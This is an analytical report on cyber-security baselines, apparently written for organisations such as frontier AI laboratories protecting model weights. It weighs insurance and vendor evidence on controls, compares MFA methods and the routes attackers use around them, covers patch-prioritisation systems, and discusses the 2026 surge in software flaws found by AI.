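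Some of the clearest results concern particular products. The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19 per cent of firms running their own Microsoft Exchange email server made a claim, against 0.14 per cent of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 per cent of those using Google's. Coalition found that organisations with exposed Fortinet devices, which provide remote access to a network, were three times as likely to claim. These results can help a buyer choose products, but part of the difference in email claims may arise because firms that still run their own server are behind on other security measures too.

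The review also includes a survey of Israeli firms by Gandal and colleagues, which comes closest to testing a baseline as a package. They studied six measures that are easy to put in place: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, EDR, no unsupported software, and encryption of data, files and email. Among firms with all six, 42 per cent reported a cyberattack in the previous year, compared with 80 per cent of firms without them.

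That is a large difference for cheap measures, and unlike most such results, it doesn't come from a company with something to sell. But firms that do all six are probably more careful in general, which makes the package look more effective than it is. Firms with EDR also notice attacks that others miss, which has the opposite effect. Gandal and colleagues didn't publish the effect of each measure, so a firm that can afford only three of the six can't use the survey to choose among them.

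### How far to trust the ranking

Few of the 18 studies were designed to show cause and effect. Woods and Seymour give the example of financial firms, whose good controls look useless because criminals target them so heavily. Researchers can see open ports and old software from outside a firm, but they need its cooperation to learn how it handles administrator accounts. Attack surface and patching may therefore rank first and second partly because they are the easiest to measure.

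Most of the data also came from companies with products to sell. Microsoft and Google both studied their own MFA, and a company is unlikely to publish evidence that its product doesn't work. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured by what the industry studies recommended. An IT team can carry out the top two measures by following free public advice, and a biased vendor would be unlikely to rank such measures highest.

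The ranking of controls seems reliable enough to guide an organisation's first spending against criminals. It also fits technical common sense, since an attacker can't exploit a service that is switched off. It is very little help in choosing controls against OC4, because the outcomes it is based on were mostly insurance claims, infected machines and hijacked accounts.

The most important finding for a budget is that how well a firm runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. The incident-response company Arete and the research firm Cyentia found that ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them. Victims who could recover their systems paid in 65 per cent of incidents, compared with 84 per cent for those who could not. Marsh McLennan's 2025 finding about rehearsed response plans also suggests this.

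### High scores for Cyber Essentials and the CIS Controls

Supporters of both schemes can quote impressive percentages. The 98.5 per cent for Cyber Essentials comes from the paper exercise, which used random flaws and assumed prompt patching. In it, the controls dealt at least partly with 135 of 137 flaws, leaving two. Even under more realistic assumptions, the share of flaws dealt with would not be the share of attacks stopped, because an intruder needs only one way in.

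Insurance figures at least concern real firms. The UK government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. On Marsh's scale that would be a ratio of 12.5, more than double the figure for hardening. Five basic controls are unlikely to achieve that on their own, and firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful anyway. The comparison does suggest that insurers and customers can use the certificate as a sign of lower risk, apart from any protection the controls provide.

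CIS's *Community Defense Model* (version 2.0, 2021) starts from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. For each of five common types of attack, it lists the techniques involved and counts those that at least one CIS safeguard defends against.

| Type of attack | Techniques covered by the first group | Techniques covered by all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
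| Malware | 77% | 94% |
| Ransomware | 78% | 92% |
| Web application hacking | 86% | 98% |
| Insider and privilege misuse | 86% | 90% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% | 95% |

These numbers measure coverage, not how often the safeguards prevent attacks. As prevention rates, they would mean that 56 basic safeguards stop targeted intrusions more reliably than they stop ordinary malware, which is implausible. A technique counts as covered if a safeguard against it exists on paper. Rare and common techniques count equally, as do safeguards that slow an attacker and those that block him. The numbers are also calculated as if the organisation had put every safeguard in place properly.

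Coverage could also, in principle, understate protection. A defender who reliably blocks one step that an attack can't avoid will stop it, even if many other techniques remain open. More often, the attacker has several ways to take each step, so an uncovered 17 per cent still leaves many options.

The model is better for ranking safeguards than for predicting results, because a safeguard that counters many techniques is likely to be a good early purchase. The top-ranked safeguard was a process for setting up systems securely and keeping them that way. This matches the hardening result from Marsh's claims data, which shares almost no data with the model.

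### Few organisations finish the list

All this evidence concerns what a baseline does when an organisation has really put it in place. Australia has unusually good figures on how often that happens. Since July 2022 the government has required its core departments and agencies to reach Level Two on all eight measures. For the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 180 government bodies, including some that the rule doesn't bind, reported their progress. These are the percentages at Level Two or higher:

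| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Office macros | 64 | 68 | 81 |
| Regular backups | 70 | 59 | 67 |
| Patching operating systems | 46 | 51 | 62 |
| Patching applications | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| Hardening everyday applications | 48 | 37 | 49 |
| Allowlisting | 57 | 36 | 48 |
| Restricting administrator accounts | 40 | 31 | 46 |
| MFA | 54 | 23 | 34 |
| All eight | 25 | 15 | 22 |

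The drop in 2024 mostly reflects the stricter rules of November 2023, and the recovery since then is real progress. But 15 years after the agency first recommended its four best measures, fewer than half of these bodies restrict administrator accounts or allowlist programs to the standard it wants. Far more have a cyber security strategy (82 per cent) or an incident response plan (90 per cent), evidently because writing a document is much easier than changing how thousands of computers work.

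The bottom row supports Marsh McLennan's warning that organisations tend to adopt controls together. If bodies adopted the eight measures independently of one another, fewer than 1 per cent would meet all eight, but 22 per cent do. That is about two-thirds of the 34 per cent that meet the MFA standard.

Old technology is one of the main obstacles to adopting a baseline. In 2025, 59 per cent of the government bodies reporting to the Australian Signals Directorate said that legacy systems had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight. The most common reasons for keeping these systems were a lack of dedicated funding and no workable replacement. A laboratory founded in the last ten years has less of this problem, so it should find the baseline cheaper to implement than a government department does. However, its researchers may install new software every day and resent being limited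 to an approved list.

Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that ASD's newer framework, ASD Essentials, sets out the results an organisation should achieve and the actions that lead to them, rather than a fixed set of technical controls. The framework rates maturity separately for each area of the business. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports that ASD will retire the older Essential Eight within two years.

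The change fits the evidence that the quality of a control matters more than its presence, but it makes checking harder. Prins Ralston, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that the new guidance would only be as good as the people carrying it out. Australia has just over 400 registered government security assessors, who work mainly with government and big business.

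Whichever list an organisation picks, it should budget for testing as well as for the controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide for assessors rates a written policy or a manager's assurance as poor evidence, a screenshot of the settings as fair, and a simulated attack on the control as excellent. To check allowlisting, for example, the assessor tries to run an unapproved program.

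## Securing sign-in

Fewer Australian government bodies meet Level Two for MFA than for any other Essential Eight measure, yet MFA has the best published data of the eight on how well it works. In those data, MFA makes a huge difference to the security of individual accounts but a fairly small one to that of the organisations that own them.

A password works for anyone who knows it, from anywhere. Criminals guess common ones, buy lists leaked from other websites, or trick people into typing them into a fake login page, a form of phishing. MFA requires a second proof, usually that the person has a particular device, so a stolen password is not enough on its own.

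### How codes, prompts and keys work

A sign-in with MFA has four steps:

1. The user enters a password, and the site checks it.
2. The site asks for proof that the user has a device already linked to the account.
3. The user supplies the proof.
4. The site gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that the browser presents with every later request, so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for each page.

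The kinds of MFA differ in the third step. With text messages, the site sends a short code to the user's phone, and the user types it in. With an authenticator app, the phone and the site share a secret set at enrolment, and each calculates the same short-lived code from that secret and the time, so there is no message to intercept. With a prompt, the phone shows a sign-in request, often with the device and location of the attempt, and the user taps yes or no.

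Codes and prompts rely on the user to notice a fake page. If the page looks right, the user types in the password and the code, and the attacker's server passes both to the real site within seconds. Both are correct, so the site lets the attacker in. A prompt fails in much the same way, because the user is expecting one and taps yes.

A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When the user registers it with a site, the key creates two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private number and sends the public one to the site. At each sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser adds the address of the page the user is on. The user touches the key, which signs the challenge and the address with the private number. The site uses the public number to check the signature and confirms that the address is its own.

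On a fake page, the browser gives the key the fake page's address. The key has no private number for that address, so it produces nothing the attacker could use to sign in to the real site, even if the user is completely fooled. There is also no code that a caller could trick the user into revealing.

Passkeys use the same method but store the private number on a phone or laptop. Many also sync between devices through a cloud account, which is convenient but makes their security depend partly on how hard that account is to take over.

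Attackers phished the passwords of some employees at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. According to Rublon, which sells sign-in products, the attackers had working logins but couldn't get past the company's security keys.

### What Google and Microsoft measured

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, looked back at Google sign-ins from February to May 2018 that they had good reason to think came from hijackers. They then checked whether Google's extra sign-in check had stopped each one. The data covered 300,000 checks served to bots (programs that try passwords automatically), 50,867 served to phishers and 453 served to people attacking 214 particular accounts. These are the shares that each method stopped:

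| Second step | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% | 100% (two attempts) |

No attack got past the hardware keys, but the sample was tiny. Only two targeted attempts were made on accounts with keys, and the margin of error for bulk phishing, 28 percentage points, suggests about a dozen attempts of that kind. The case for keys rests mainly on how they work, and the counts are consistent with it.

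Doerfler and colleagues suggest that prompts did better than texts because a prompt can show the user that the sign-in comes from an unfamiliar place, and because attackers can't get one by taking over a phone number. Text codes can also stay valid for hours or days, while app codes change every 30 to 60 seconds.

The percentages count single checks, and a determined attacker tries again. Successful targeted attacks involved between one and nine checks. If each attempt were independent, four tries against text codes would succeed about 67 per cent of the time, and four against prompts about 34 per cent. (They probably aren't independent, since someone who spots one fake message may be warier of the next.)

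Google's *New research* (2019) describes these attackers as hack-for-hire groups that charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for more than a month. The price fits an OC1 budget, although the persistence is closer to OC2. The 76 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how well text codes would work against an intelligence service.

The Microsoft figure of 99 per cent comes from a study of business accounts, *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). Microsoft can't count every break-in, because many victims change their password and tell nobody, so the study borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to estimate drug use. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without. The researchers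 used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the true total these cases made up, and scaled up the counts accordingly.

The estimated risk of compromise over the five months was 0.0079 per cent with MFA and 1.0071 per cent without, a reduction of 99.22 per cent. Meyer and colleagues also examined 7,861 accounts with MFA where an attacker tried to use a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56 per cent of those attacks. Text codes failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, app codes in 0.99 per cent and prompts in 0.97 per cent.

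The leaked-password result is the more reliable of the two because every account in that group faced an attacker with the right password. The 99.22 per cent figure compares accounts that have MFA with accounts that don't, and the people who use and manage accounts with MFA may be more careful in other ways. The reviewers also started from suspicious activity, so both counts would miss an intruder whose activity looked normal.

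The two studies measured attacks as they were in 2018 and 2022, but Microsoft still stands by the result. Microsoft (2025) put the reduction from modern MFA at more than 99 per cent, and Microsoft (2026) names phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards.

### Why the same control looked weak in insurance data

Firms with full MFA scored 1.44, the lowest ratio of the eleven controls that Marsh McLennan tested. Firms that required it only for remote access scored 1.25, and those that required it for their most critical data scored 0.84, which amounts to no benefit.

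Incomplete rollout probably explains much of this. At Microsoft's rates, a firm with 2,000 accounts and no MFA should expect about 20 compromised accounts in five months, so at least one is practically certain. With MFA on every account, the chance of at least one drops to about 15 per cent. If the firm exempts 100 accounts, the chance rises to about 69 per cent, and an attacker who needs only one account will look for the exemptions. These figures treat every account as average and independent of the others.

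*No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026), an article for a company that sells sign-in software, describes two ransomware victims that had only partly deployed MFA. International Control Services told its insurer that it used MFA for administrator access, but MFA protected only its firewall, and the attack came through an administrator account without it. The company and its insurer agreed to void the policy in 2022. A questionnaire that relies on firms' own answers, like Marsh McLennan's, would count such a firm as having MFA. The Canadian city of Hamilton had MFA in only some departments when ransomware struck in February 2024. Its insurer refused about C$5 million in claims because missing MFA was a root cause, and the recovery cost C$18.3 million in total.

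Other differences between the firms can push the ratio either way. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites data from Arete and Cyentia in which 69 per cent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. MFA doesn't help a victim restore its files, so the gap probably arises because firms with MFA are better run in general, which would make MFA look more effective in claims data than it is. Heavier and more skilled attacks on Marsh's larger clients could push the ratio the other way.

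MFA also can't stop attacks that involve no sign-in. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition of a yearly breach study by Verizon, a US telecoms company, 13 per cent of more than 22,000 breaches began with the abuse of credentials (passwords and other sign-in details), while 31 per cent began with a software flaw. Descope, another seller of sign-in software, reports that credential abuse appeared at some stage in 39 per cent. A sign-in control that prevented all of that 39 per cent would have a ratio of about 1.6 on Marsh's scale, and one that prevented only the 13 per cent would have about 1.15. Marsh's 1.44 falls between them. The comparison is rough, since many of the victims in Verizon's study already had some MFA and Verizon changed how it classifies breaches.

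Risk & Insurance reports that 90 to 100 per cent of firms in Marsh's 2025 data had MFA, so the type of MFA now matters more than whether a firm has it. Marsh McLennan found that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds, a modest gain and again a correlation. Phishing-resistant MFA is still uncommon. In a 2026 survey of 200 managers at US and Canadian financial institutions, Herzenstein's company found that only 28 per cent of staff MFA was phishing-resistant, yet 82 per cent of the managers were confident they could stop an account takeover.

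### How attackers get past MFA now

The most common route in Microsoft's data is to steal the session token after the user has signed in. Malware called an infostealer copies passwords and tokens from an infected computer, and criminals sell them. A hardware key doesn't help because the token is proof that the user has already passed every check. Shorter sessions and keeping malware off the computer help.

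Relay phishing automates the fake-page trick and captures the token. Criminals now rent it as a service. *BigBear 2.0 Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA at 258 Firms* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on one such service. Another, Tycoon2FA, sent phishing messages to more than 500,000 organisations a month, according to Microsoft figures that Herzenstein cites. Hardware keys and passkeys stop relay phishing unless the account also accepts a text code as a fallback.

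Other attackers use the phone. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a criminal group that impersonated employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change MFA settings. A hardware key gives no protection if the help desk will register a new one for an impostor. Callers also target employees directly. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes callers who posed as IT support and stole executives' sessions. In November 2026 Okta, which runs sign-in systems for other companies, said that a group it tracks was still talking employees through fake login pages. Passkeys can stop that group's phishing kit, according to CyberSec24's *Vishing Gang Uses Fake Login Pages to Steal MFA Codes* (2026).

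In Microsoft's alerts for April to June 2025, more than 97 per cent of attacks on accounts were password guessing. Token theft by malware made up 2.4 per cent, relay phishing 0.24 per cent and direct attacks on MFA 0.003 per cent. These are shares of attempts, and the shares of successful attacks would differ because guessing takes little effort and nearly always fails.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 break-in cases of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Voice phishing (phishing by phone call) started 11 per cent of intrusions, and email phishing started 6 per cent. Kutscher attributes the decline of email phishing to better automated defences, an example of attackers switching methods as defences improve. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common way in for Mandiant's cloud cases, at 23 per cent, ahead of stolen credentials at 16 per cent.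 Mandiant sees only the victims who hire it, so these shares lean towards serious incidents.

The help-desk route is probably the cheapest of these to close. Staff can call the employee back on a number already on file or ask a manager to confirm the request, and they can require an in-person check for anyone with administrator rights.

### What hardware keys cost for 2,000 staff

The estimate below assumes every employee gets two keys, so that losing one doesn't lock them out. For planning, it uses round prices of about $30 for a basic key or $60 for one that also supports older sign-in methods. A bulk buyer should replace these with a quote. The estimate also assumes staff time costs $100 an hour.

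| Item | Assumption | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 4,000 at $30 | $120,000 | – |
| Delivery | $10 per person | $20,000 | – |
| Enrolment | Half an hour per person | $100,000 | – |
| Connecting and maintaining systems | One engineer at $200,000, then a quarter of one | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Lost keys | 200 a year, each costing a new key and an hour of staff time | $26,000 | $26,000 |
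| New staff | 300 a year, with keys, delivery and enrolment | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Total | | $502,000 | $112,000 |

Over three years that comes to $726,000, or about $121 per employee per year. Keys make up about a quarter of the total, and choosing the $60 model raises the yearly cost to about $153 per employee. Passkeys on phones and laptops that staff already have would save most of the hardware cost but very little of the engineering cost.

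Forgotten keys could cost more than lost ones. In Google's data, people who used two-factor sign-in passed 82 per cent of text-code checks but only 67 per cent of hardware-key checks. Almost everyone who used a key succeeded, so the failures were mostly people who gave up or chose another method. If each employee lost one hour a year to a key left at home, the annual cost would rise by $200,000, nearly doubling.

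The insurance data suggest that buying keys for the whole staff is not worth the money for an ordinary firm that already uses prompts. About 9.6 per cent of Marsh's clients had a claim or reported an incident in a year. Reducing that by 9 per cent would lower it by less than one percentage point, so at $242,000 a year the keys pay for themselves only if an average incident costs about $28 million. The US insurer Chubb put its average claim for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue at about $4.4 million in 2025, according to Herzenstein.

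A frontier laboratory has far more to lose, and it can start with the 100 employees who administer systems or can reach the weights. Security keys for them would cost $6,000, plus about $5,000 of their time and a share of the engineering cost, which makes this among the cheapest protection a laboratory can buy. Firms with no MFA at all have another reason to act, because insurers may refuse to cover them. A UK broker told an insurance publication in August 2026 that insurers' answer to such firms is now "probably an outright no".

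### What it buys at each tier

If every account has MFA of any kind, an OC1 attacker can do almost nothing with a guessed or leaked password. Hardware keys add little protection at this tier, except against an attacker who spends the OC1 budget on hiring a better hacker.

The extra money spent on security keys buys the most protection against OC2. A lone professional can rent a relay kit that defeats codes and prompts, but the kit does not work against keys. The attacker then has to find a stolen session, an account exempt from the key requirement, or a help desk willing to bypass it.

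An OC3 syndicate has the time to try all of those, so keys need strict reset procedures and well-protected computers. Keys do almost nothing against an OC3 insider, whose sign-in is genuine, except make it harder to use a colleague's account.

No published data measure how well sign-in controls work against the state tiers. Security keys are still worth having against them, since an intelligence service that can't get in by phishing must use a more expensive or riskier method, such as a zero-day or a recruited employee. It may also be able to bypass the sign-in page, as hackers did in 2023 when they used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that the sign-in system normally issues.

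## Patching and shrinking what is exposed

Sign-in controls can't prevent the 31 per cent of breaches in Verizon's 2026 study that began with a software flaw. That share was up from 20 per cent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, and software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they all predate this year's surge in flaws found by AI. Mandiant's share for 2025 was almost the same, at 32 per cent. But the share can change a lot within months. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco's incident responders saw it fall from 62 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 40 per cent in the fourth.

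An organisation can respond by installing fixes faster or by running fewer programs that an attacker can reach.

### The race after a fix comes out

When a vendor releases a patch, it usually publishes a notice of the flaw, which gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Attackers read these notices, and they can compare the program before and after the patch to find the code that changed and work out what the flaw was. Then they write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and use it on machines that haven't been updated.

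Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports this as 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023, minus 1 for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. A negative number means attacks began before the patch existed. Patching still matters because the figures combine zero-days with flaws that attackers exploited only after the fix, and a quick defender can still patch those in time.

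Defenders are getting slower, however. The US cyber agency CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The median time between a flaw's publication and its listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the median time organisations took to fully patch a listed flaw rose from 32 days to 43. They fully fixed only 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent, according to Hive Security (2026), which summarises Verizon's data.

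### Choosing which flaws to fix first

Patching everything at once would be mostly wasted work, because only about 5 per cent of known flaws are ever exploited. In the sample used in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), attackers had exploited 276 of 6,550 flaws (4.2 per cent). IT teams also spend time testing each patch before installing it widely, and a bad patch can take a system down.

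Suppose a laboratory's systems contain 2,000 known flaws, attackers will use 100 of them, and each fix takes four hours of staff time at $100 an hour. Fixing everything costs $800,000, or $8,000 for each flaw that attackers would have used. Real costs are often lower, because one update can fix dozens of flaws and laptops can update automatically. Choosing which flaws to fix matters most for servers and network equipment, where someone has to test each update.

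There are three common ways to choose:

- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.
- KEV lists flaws that someone has already exploited.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of its inputs, which include the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and any exploit code in public circulation.

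Researchers compare these methods by coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers really exploit. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced the third version of EPSS, compared rules that require a comparable amount of patching:

| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
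| EPSS, version 2 | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS, version 3 | 90.4% | 24.1% |

A team that chooses what to fix by severity would have to fix 58.1 per cent of all published flaws to reach 82 per cent coverage. With EPSS, it would have to fix 7.3 per cent. In the example above, that would cut the cost from about $465,000 to about $58,000.

The system's own developers ran that test, and EPSS had a smaller lead in a harder one. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, took the flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They dropped any flaw already on KEV, picked the top 5 per cent of the rest by each method (1,919 flaws), and checked which flaws joined KEV in the next 180 days. Of the 40 that did, EPSS had caught 16 and CVSS 5, and 21 were missed by both.

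CVSS did badly partly because it gives so many flaws the same score. Of the 1,919 places on its list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule chose most of the list. Even the luckiest tie-break would have caught only 9. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but the numbers are small and a different tie-break could have reversed the order. Both tests used the fourth version of EPSS, and a fifth came out in June 2026.

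Martinuz and Ceravolo set aside the 92 flaws from the 2025 group that reached KEV within 30 days of publication, but these are just as useful to a buyer as the 40 that arrived later. Seventy of the 92 were listed within a week. So of the flaws that reached the list within seven months, about 70 per cent did so in the first month and more than half in the first week. The 92 are roughly one in 430 of the flaws published in the period. Fixing them within days is very little work compared with following any scoring rule, and a monthly patching cycle would be too slow for most of them.

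KEV looks perfectly efficient here only because efficiency is measured against KEV itself. CISA can add a flaw only after an attack using it has been discovered, and an attack may never be discovered if a spy uses the exploit sparingly. EPSS probably has the same weakness, since it predicts exploitation in general. It also doesn't account for what a particular machine does or how much damage an attack on it would cause.

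A sensible routine for a laboratory is therefore to fix KEV flaws within days and the rest in order of EPSS score, but to put any flaw on a system that can reach the weights first, whatever its score. EPSS scores also need rechecking because they can change quickly. One flaw published in December 2025 had an EPSS probability of 3.5 per cent after a week and 63.8 per cent after a month, and CISA added it to KEV the following March.

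### Twelve years of targeted campaigns

The best direct evidence on capable attackers comes from *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022), which uses more than 500 public reports to document 352 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats (APTs) between 2008 and January 2020. APTs are skilled groups, many of them state-backed, that pursue chosen targets over long periods.

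Only 162 of the campaigns exploited a software flaw. Most of the others relied on spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person). Of the campaigns that did exploit a flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public, although state hackers are popularly thought to rely on zero-days.

Di Tizio and colleagues then simulated a company that runs five common programs: Microsoft Office, Adobe's Flash Player, Acrobat Reader and Air, and the software that runs Java programs. For each month, they worked out which versions the company would have had under a given updating policy and checked whether each campaign's exploits would have worked on them. The five programs covered 44 per cent of the 162 campaigns, or about 72.

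| Policy | Updates in 12 years | Campaigns that could have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Install every new version at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every new version, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only when a flaw becomes public, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every new version, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only when a flaw becomes public, three months late | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every new version, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |
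| Only when a flaw becomes public, seven months late | 44 | 85–86% |

The figures are ranges because the dates give only the month. The lower figure assumes that the company updated before an attack in the same month, and the higher figure assumes that the attack came first.

In the best case, waiting one month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. Odds are the chance of compromise divided by the chance of escaping it, so they rise by a larger factor than the probability does. An increase from 22 to 58 per cent, for example, multiplies the odds by 4.9 but the probability by only about 2.6.

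As the middle column shows, a company that has to test updates for a month before installing them gets nearly the same protection from 44 updates as from 357. Di Tizio and colleagues suggest that this is partly because new versions bring new flaws, so a late updater keeps moving to code that attackers have just learned to break. In their simulations, paying for warning of flaws before publication helped very little.

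These percentages are probably too high, because the simulation assumes that once a group has an exploit, it keeps using it until 2020. Seventy-two campaigns is also a small sample, and public reports leave out the campaigns that nobody caught. The comparison between policies is more reliable than any single percentage.

The percentages also apply only to campaigns that exploit a flaw. If the other programs behaved like these five, updating immediately instead of a month late would have stopped about 3 to 17 per cent of all 352 campaigns. This estimate assumes that no group would have switched to phishing when its exploit failed, though many would have.

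Patching quickly has probably become more valuable since 2020. Data measured in months can't distinguish a company that patches in two days from one that takes three weeks, and that difference now often determines whether a company fixes a flaw before attackers exploit it.

### Removing a service instead of patching it

Shrinking the attack surface often protects better than faster patching, mainly because a switched-off service needs no patches and attackers can't use its undiscovered flaws. The team switches a service off once, but has to patch again for every new flaw. Switching it off also stops password guessing. In the 18 studies of real firms that Woods and Seymour reviewed, attack surface ranked ahead of patching speed, and insurers' claims data give some idea of how large the differences are.

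The insurer At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which let remote staff into a company's internal network. The rest of the table comes from another insurer: Coalition (2022) for email, Coalition (2023) for unsupported software and unfixed flaws, and Coalition (2024) for exposed devices.

| What the firm has | Likelihood of an attack or claim |
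|---|---|
| A Cisco or Citrix VPN of one common type | Nearly 7 times that of firms with no VPN detected (ransomware only) |
| A Cisco ASA firewall exposed to the internet | Nearly 5 times |
| A VPN it runs on its own equipment | Nearly 4 times that of firms with a cloud VPN or none (ransomware only) |
| Software its vendor no longer supports | 3 times |
| Remote desktop access exposed to the internet | 2.5 times |
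| Its own Microsoft Exchange email server | 2.2 times that of firms using Microsoft's cloud email |
| An exposed Fortinet device | 2 times |
| At least one unfixed critical flaw | 1.3 times |

Only the bottom row, which is the smallest, is about slow patching. The other rows mostly describe equipment that a firm could replace or take off the internet.

Company size and general carelessness could explain part of these gaps, as with other claims data. In At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), firms with revenue of $100 million to $500 million made ransomware claims about 4.5 times as often as firms below $25 million, and larger firms are more likely to run their own VPN. Both insurers also sell security services, so they gain when customers worry about old equipment.

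Size doesn't easily explain the trend in VPN attacks, though. At-Bay traced 38 per cent of its customers' ransomware attacks to VPNs in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025. With remote desktop included, the 2025 figure was 87 per cent. Claims that began with remote access cost $433,000 on average, about twice the overall average.

The criminal group Akira accounted for more than 40 per cent of the 2025 ransomware claims, and 86 per cent of its victims had a SonicWall device. At-Bay concluded that Akira chose victims by their equipment, regardless of company size. That is OC2 or OC3 behaviour, and a firm without the device would mostly have avoided these attacks. Patching alone would not have been enough, because in one attack At-Bay describes, the intruders used stolen VPN credentials.

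Closing ports is the cheapest first step. A team scans its own internet addresses from outside its network and switches off or hides whatever doesn't need to be public. Many firms haven't done this. More than 65 per cent of businesses applying to Coalition for insurance had at least one login page open to the internet, according to Carrier Management (2025).

Email takes more work. Microsoft stopped supporting Exchange 2016 and 2019 on 14 October 2025, with a six-month extension for firms that were still moving. Anyone still running them has both of the problems in the table. In *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange*, written for Coalition, Andersen (2025) recommends moving to hosted email, where the provider does the patching. Until then, he advises putting the login page behind a VPN with MFA. That helps, but the VPN is then exposed instead and needs the same scrutiny.

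Moving to hosted email helps more against criminals than against states. The firm no longer runs a server it may patch late, but its mail now sits with a provider that intelligence services have strong reasons to attack. In 2023, hackers used forged sign-in tokens to get into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted. A laboratory can reasonably use hosted email for ordinary business while keeping out anything that would help a thief reach the weights.

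### The flood of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and began using it with selected partners to repair important software. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

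By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 of the open-source projects that much of the internet depends on, and it knew of 97 patches, according to the company's dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quotes. Outside security firms reviewed 1,752 flaws and confirmed more than 90 per cent, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*. A fix took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Until a fix comes out, anyone with a comparable model may find the same flaw.

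The load then moved to the teams that install patches. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly published flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. At $100 an hour, 1,000 full-time contractors would cost about $4 million a week.

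Hendrix and Faler link hurried patches to outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the US aviation regulator, all within one week in November. A laboratory that drops all testing to patch faster may therefore only be trading losses from attacks for losses from outages.

The number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number published. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is a yearly pace of about 210, up by two-thirds, while the number of published flaws has more than doubled. The average new flaw is therefore probably a little less likely to be exploited than before, which makes it more important to choose the right ones to patch. Greig reports that the researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to quick attacks on flaws that already had patches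 than to new zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and build exploits. Fast patching can stop these attacks if the team picks the right flaws.

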